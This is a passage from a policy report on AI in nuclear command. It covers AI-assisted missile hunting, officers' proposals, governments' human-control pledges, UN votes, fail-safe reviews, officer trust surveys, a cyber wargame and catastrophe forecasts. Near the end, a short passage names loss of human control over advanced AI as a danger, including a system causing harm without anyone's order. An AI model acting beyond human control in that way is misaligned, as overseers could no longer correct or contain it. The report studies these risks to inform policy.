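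American forces attacked missile sites throughout the war with Iran. On 10 March General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent. Iran had fired about 500 ballistic missiles in the opening days, so it may also have been running short or saving what it had left. Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI contributed to the decline.

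AI is useful for these attacks because mobile launchers hide and move, and software can search far more images than analysts can. But a launcher may be in the open only briefly, so people have the least time to check in the attacks where AI helps most.

When a military uses AI against a nuclear state, the main danger is how that state reacts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that if AI can find and track another country's nuclear forces, that country may doubt its forces would survive an attack and build more of them. It might also decide to launch on warning. Promises about human control do not address this problem, because a state could keep every nuclear decision in human hands and still use AI to hunt an enemy's nuclear missiles with conventional weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear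 Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats AI in non-nuclear weapons as a nuclear risk in its own right.

### What is known about nuclear forces

American officers have said the most in public about AI in nuclear command. Most of the statements in the table come from TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), which reports on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers and two earlier speeches by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command. The entry on warning comes from Agahi's account of Northrop Grumman's work.

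| Function | What officials or companies have described | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software that judges from speed, shape and altitude whether an object is a missile | In development in 2024 |
| Communications | AI that picks the fastest and most secure route for an order | An idea in 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | AI that spots trends in attacks on the network | An idea in 2025 |
| Maintenance | AI that predicts faults and helps to plan upgrades | An idea for nuclear systems; other parts of the military already use it |
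| Planning and advice | "Human-led decision support tools" for leaders | In development in 2024 |

None of the officers gave a budget or a date for putting these tools into service. Later statements are more confident but no more specific. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, says AI is already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, and lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Depp and Scharre's finding that nuclear uses of AI have low priority at the Pentagon could still be accurate if AI is reaching nuclear decisions mainly through the general intelligence and planning systems that worry Shanahan most.

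Using software to route orders is probably the safest idea in the table. General Ty Neuman, who directs plans for the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, argued that a human operator could not tell which of a hundred signal paths an enemy had compromised. If the software chose a bad path, the order might arrive late or not at all, which would weaken deterrence. But a false order should still fail, because the crews check its codes.

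Neuman said a person had to stay in the loop to check the output, because if someone corrupted the data, "we have no way" of knowing whether the output was right. But a person with no other source of information couldn't tell either.

Cotton gave the clearest example of what a planning tool might do. If a president asked for a particular kind of strike, Cotton would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. This would not help during a missile warning, when the president has to use the ready-made options anyway. It would matter most in a regional war, when a president was considering using a few nuclear weapons first. In that case the couple of hours might be useful, because lawyers and advisers could raise objections and the president could reconsider.

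That case may become more important. NBC News reported in August that Elbridge Colby, who is leading a Pentagon review of nuclear strategy, wants to give the president more "credible" options for regional war with tactical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). A quick planning tool would make such options much easier to produce.

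### What governments have promised

The table draws on *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a list of each government's statements by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, which last reviewed it in July 2026. India's statement of October 2026 comes from News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls* (2026).

| State | Main commitment | Part of the process it covers |
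|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) | Information and execution |
| Britain and France | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use (2022, jointly with the United States) | Information and execution |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); people take "ultimate responsibility" (2025) | The decision |
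| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (2026, in translation) | Unspecified |
| India | The decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans" (2026) | The decision |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | The decision |

The association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. Britain also promised in 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI its systems used.

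China made its commitment in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is the only one of these promises that two rival nuclear powers have made together. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, on the New Paradigms Forum, calls it "low-hanging fruit", because leaders were never likely to hand that decision to a machine. That is a fair judgement of its content, but the two governments at least showed they could agree on something.

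Russia's report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty includes the line about a "decisive role", which qualifies observers' frequent description of Russia as the great power without a comparable pledge. Russia's wording is still the hardest to test. In 2024 it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them clearly. A Russian official could also argue that Perimeter's automatic mode respects the 2026 wording, because a leader's judgement would be decisive in switching the system on.

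American law is narrower than American policy. In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision covers only the execution of a decision, such as a crew turning its keys, and would not stop the military from using AI alone to produce a warning or a list of options.

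The wording of American policy has also changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version of May 2026 applies "in all cases" but drops the reference to critical actions. The drafters may only have wanted to shorten the sentence. Read strictly, though, the old wording required a person at every critical step in preparing the president's information, while the new wording might require only one person somewhere in the process.

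### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole, not only over the launch decision. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies on how they would do this. The resolution is not legally binding.

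The General Assembly adopted the resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it, though several had already promised something similar. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The researchers also report Pakistan's complaint that the resolution left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how much states disclose.

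On the same day, the United States voted against a more general resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. The American delegation feared "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution passed by 167 to 5 and led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

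The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who include the five oldest nuclear powers, hold a review conference every few years. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals to keep nuclear command under human control at first had unusually broad support at the conference that ended in May 2026. According to InDepthNews (2026), only Russia opposed the language on AI in the earlier drafts, and the later text left that language out. The conference ended without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The main obstacle, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme.

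On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called on nuclear states to ensure human control, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the meeting.

### What the pledges leave open

Software could raise the alarm and rank the strike options, a warning officer could forward its report unchecked, and the president could approve the top option. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a person would make the decision, and section 1638, because crews would still turn keys. It might even satisfy the broader American, British and French wording, because an officer would be "involved" in informing the president. If the unnamed officers' account is right, Lavender would also meet a requirement that a person make the decision, because a person approved every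 target.

The United States would break its promise if it built the automated response system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, at least if the machine could launch with no human decision. But an article in War on the Rocks argues that ruling out a machine that takes control of the weapons does little to reduce the risk of unintended launches. That seems right, because a president believing a false warning is at least as plausible a route to a mistaken launch. The Arms Control Association notes that governments have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

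Governments have a reason to be vague, because an enemy who knew exactly what information a president would see, and how officers checked it, would know what to fake. But they can make some of the important rules public. The Pentagon has let outsiders describe its rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, which probably discourages attempts to deceive the system. A government could also promise that officers will keep a direct line to the sensors, or that every list of options for the president will include waiting.

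The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. These are independent, periodic examinations of how a country's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave as their designers intended and can be tested adequately. She also thinks the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert.

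Such a team could trace every warning and casualty figure that reaches the president back to its source, and check whether two reports that look independent have passed through the same model. It could time officers as they check an AI's output in exercises, and plant errors to see how many they catch. Those measurements would be a much better guide to human control than a promise, but they would go out of date. The Pentagon had to find replacements for Claude in the middle of a war, so a review every few years could easily miss a change of model. Shanahan adds that no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, so he recommends the precautionary principle, under which the military would not use AI where it cannot rule out catastrophic failure.

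Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements between rival states that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. Such agreements would reassure an adversary more than a secret review would. They are also much harder to reach, since no nuclear-armed state would vote even for a non-binding request to publish its policy. A fail-safe review needs no other government's consent, and a country that finds a fault in its own warning system also makes its enemies safer.

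## What officers, officials and experts understand about AI and other new risks

A team reviewing AI in nuclear command can spot a dangerous fault only if its members have some idea of what could go wrong. They need to understand the consequences of using AI, in the same sense that a president would need to understand the consequences of a launch. Trusting AI doesn't give them that understanding, and knowing how it works isn't enough. An engineer might know exactly why a model makes mistakes but never have considered what a president would do with a mistaken report. Surveys of military officers mostly measure trust in AI.

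### What makes senior officers trust an AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment with officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the American military will choose its generals and admirals from officers like them. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The survey software randomly varied nine features, such as the system's precision, how much control a person kept, and how many civilians it killed. Officers rated their trust in each system on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to values from 0 to 1.

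Civilian deaths affected officers' trust most, and trust was 0.31 lower for the systems that killed the most civilians than for those that killed no more than two. Officers rated the most precise systems 0.11 above the least precise, and fully autonomous systems 0.09 below those that shared control with a person. They also trusted systems operated entirely by hand less than those with shared control, so they seem to prefer a division of labour. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much.

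These officers were clearly sensitive to consequences, at least when given them in writing. One would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Many people in the surveys about bombing Iran accepted far more civilian deaths per soldier saved, though they were choosing a strike and this officer was explaining a rating. Still, the deadliest systems scored 0.47 on average, just below the neutral midpoint of the scale. The highest toll was apparently one to two thousand civilians, so some officers must have been willing to trust such a system if it did enough for their own side.

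In a small test of consistency, officers also rated one description twice, before and after the other nine, and their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but they may have remembered their first answer from a few minutes earlier. A harder test would change the wording or order of the options while keeping the outcomes the same, as in the experiments that shifted the public's answers about nuclear strikes.

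It is less clear that the ratings measure trust, which Lushenko defines as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An international rule doesn't in itself make software more reliable, and a system that kills many civilians may be working as its designers expected. The officers were probably also rating how acceptable each system was. Turunen and Keinonen asked about acceptability more directly when they surveyed students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025.

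The scenario is also quite different from a president's decision. The experiment was meant to be about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes equipment that soldiers use in a conventional war. Lushenko argues that officers would apply similar standards at every level, and suggests that researchers who doubt this should repeat the experiment with decisions about deterrence or ending a war. The doubt seems reasonable, because a commander can often find out whether a drone hit its target but may never learn whether advice about an enemy's intentions was right.

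As further support, he cites a study of senior British officers, who he says judge AI by much the same factors. The study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise people's abilities beyond normal limits. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel. Participants rated the importance of nine ethical principles, such as informed consent and human dignity, so the study is not evidence about trust in AI.

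Officers' trust did not depend on whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a similar result from crisis games in early 2023, whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. The players may have thought AI would make little difference in a crisis. Or they may not have known what to do with the information, whereas experienced officials would understand why it mattered if a rival had twice as many missiles.

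### What cadets know about AI

Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets two factual questions about AI. Only 33 of them (14 per cent) answered both correctly, compared with 25 of 9,000 people (0.28 per cent) in the 2022 public survey. This gap exaggerates the cadets' advantage, partly because the surveys were three years apart. The cadets' average knowledge score was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the average of 0.27 among members of the public of similar age and education.

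Greater knowledge did not come with greater trust. The cadets' average trust in AI was 0.61, almost the same as the comparison group's 0.59. Differences were much larger on the individual questions behind those averages. The table gives net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Public of similar age and education |
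|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial uses | +88 | +73 |
| It is exciting | +80 | +62 |
| I worry about its dangers | +36 | +16 |
| It is more accurate than humans | −7 | +27 |
| It is sinister | −33 | +7 |

The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI, more worried about it and less impressed by its accuracy. Opinions like these can cancel out in a single trust score, so the score is a poor guide to what people think. An officer who doubts that a machine is more accurate than people but sees many uses for it could have the same average score as one who is moderately positive about everything, though the first officer's attitude is more useful.

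But people can worry about AI without understanding it. The question named no specific dangers, so a cadet who feared a false missile warning and one who feared unemployment could have given the same answer. Two quiz questions cannot show whether an officer knows how a particular warning system behaves under jamming. The surveys measured attitudes in detail but technical knowledge only briefly, and none had respondents predict the consequences of using an AI in a crisis.

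### Judging an unfamiliar weapon

The evidence on cyberattacks against nuclear command is better, because researchers have watched people make plans. Schneider and colleagues ran a wargame in which each of 115 teams acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took control of the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

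The researchers randomly assigned teams to one of four conditions. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably prevent the enemy from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. In the other two conditions, either both sides had one or neither did.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
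|---|---|---|---|
| Had the weapon, own system safe | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had the weapon, own system vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No weapon, own system vulnerable | 28% | Not available to them | None |
| No weapon, own system safe | 28% | Not available to them | None |

In the game, vulnerable teams without a cyber weapon tended to hold back, partly because they doubted their own missiles would work. Many strategists expect the opposite, that a state will strike early if it fears losing control of its missiles. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent about three, so the difference between those two groups means little.

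Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was the main danger. The handouts described the weapon and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, with the same uncertainties, yet players tended to rely on their own weapon and play down the enemy's. Part of this conclusion is open to question, because the handout said the weapon had a high probability of success. Players therefore had good reason to expect it to work, and the vulnerable teams that held back evidently believed in such weapons too. The evidence of overconfidence is stronger among the teams without the weapon. A little over 30 per cent of them included a cyberattack on the enemy's nuclear command in their second plan, although their handout said they had no access to it.

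The players' clearest mistake was misjudging how an enemy would respond. Many described the cyberattack as a "less escalatory option" because they expected it to stay hidden, although the handout warned that the enemy might eventually trace it. But some of the vulnerable teams, who were in the position of that enemy, planned to automate retaliation or give lower-ranking commanders authority to launch. One team told its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to a successful attack on its command system, so a successful cyberattack on that team would have started a nuclear war.

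Relevant experience does not seem to have prevented players from choosing the cyberattack. More than half were professionals with at least fifteen years' experience, and nuclear and cyber specialists were among those who chose it. The published results do not compare specialists with other players, so specialists may still have chosen it less often. Discussion restrained some individuals. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

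The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, and no opponent responded to the teams' plans, so the players never found out what their attack would have led to. Real officials are in much the same position, because no state is known to have disabled another's nuclear command in a crisis. The result would also depend on details that are hard to learn. Networked systems differ, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised ones can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones make unintended escalation more likely.

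### Estimates of catastrophe

No similar game with randomly assigned teams seems to exist for engineered pandemics. The evidence on that risk consists mostly of forecasts, which also allow a comparison between nuclear war and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and later checked the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which reports that 169 people took part. Some were experts on a particular danger, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future.

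The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Wash Park Prophet (2023), a personal blog that reports the nuclear estimates, describes this as about 100 times worse than Covid-19. The estimates for a catastrophe from any cause come from the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Catastrophe by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Expert estimate divided by superforecaster estimate |
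|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |

The experts' estimate for nuclear war was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for AI was nearly six times as high. The two groups also disagreed about whether nuclear war or AI was more dangerous. Comparing the experts' two figures needs some care, because nuclear specialists gave one and AI specialists gave the other, and some may have chosen their subject because it frightened them. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8 per cent, slightly below their figure for a natural one.

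Participants in the tournament had good reasons to agree, since they discussed their forecasts in teams and could win money for accuracy, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did not converge on most of the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how, in the spring of 2023, the organisers brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed so strongly.

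By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025.

The experts' forecasting record does not show that they are also right about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no relationship between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Someone can also underestimate how quickly AI will improve without underestimating how much harm it will do.

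The surprises should still push the superforecasters' figures up. When they had to assume that AI as capable as people, or comparably transformative, would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their low estimate therefore depended partly on expecting slow progress, and progress has since been faster than they expected.

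The newest follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked about a catastrophe from any source and, separately, about one "directly caused by AI". Respondents also estimated the chance of smaller disasters, financial losses from cybercrime and democratic decline in large economies. These questions cover more of the ways AI could do harm, but they leave one case unclear. If a president launched nuclear weapons because an AI had mistaken sunlight for missiles, a forecaster could reasonably count the deaths under nuclear war, AI or both.

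### Whether nuclear understanding carries over

Anyone estimating the effects of a nuclear weapon can start from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, decades of tests and physical models of blast and fire. The remaining disputes, about fire and soot, are mostly over measurable quantities. There is no comparable case of an AI catastrophe, and experts don't agree on how one would happen or on what should count as one. The tournament counted deaths, while the 2023 project with sceptics also treated very low self-reported well-being as a bad outcome.

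*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 per cent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be over 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. The tournament's experts had put the chance of catastrophe from all causes at 20 per cent. The 24 risks surely overlap, and the 272 experts may have had much smaller disasters in mind than the tournament's experts did. An official told that a risk is "5 per cent likely to be catastrophic" needs to ask how many people would be harmed, and by when, to know what that means.

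Some nuclear experience probably carries over to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build AI that surpasses people. One country could fall behind, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from the Cold War. Nuclear officers also know from their own false alarms why two reports from the same source shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence, and that lesson applies directly to AI.

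Other habits of nuclear planning apply less well to AI. Planners can count an enemy's missiles and silos, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore both believe they were ahead. Rendall and colleagues also argue that AI has no equivalent yet of the crisis procedures that the superpowers spent decades developing. Losing control of an AI is the least familiar danger, because nuclear safeguards mainly ensure that only the right person can order a launch. They would do little to contain a system that caused harm without anyone giving an order.

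No study seems to have tested whether people who understand nuclear effects make better judgements about AI than other people do. The tournament's finding that accuracy about the near future did little to predict long-run estimates is discouraging, although it concerns forecasting skill, not knowledge of weapons. In the cyber wargame, too, some nuclear specialists chose an attack that would have provoked some of the other teams into a nuclear response.

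Training programmes have begun to bring specialists in nuclear policy and AI together. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which gives mid-career national security professionals practical experience of AI. The first group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Two Black Boxes*, written after that visit, Murphy stresses that nuclear policymakers and AI developers urgently need to learn more about each other's work. According to the European Leadership Network, the institute has also run a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command.

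No published study appears to have measured whether such programmes improve anyone's judgement. Participants will probably learn a good deal about how models work, but the aircraft experiments suggest that a little knowledge of AI can lead people to rely on it more before they get better at judging its advice.
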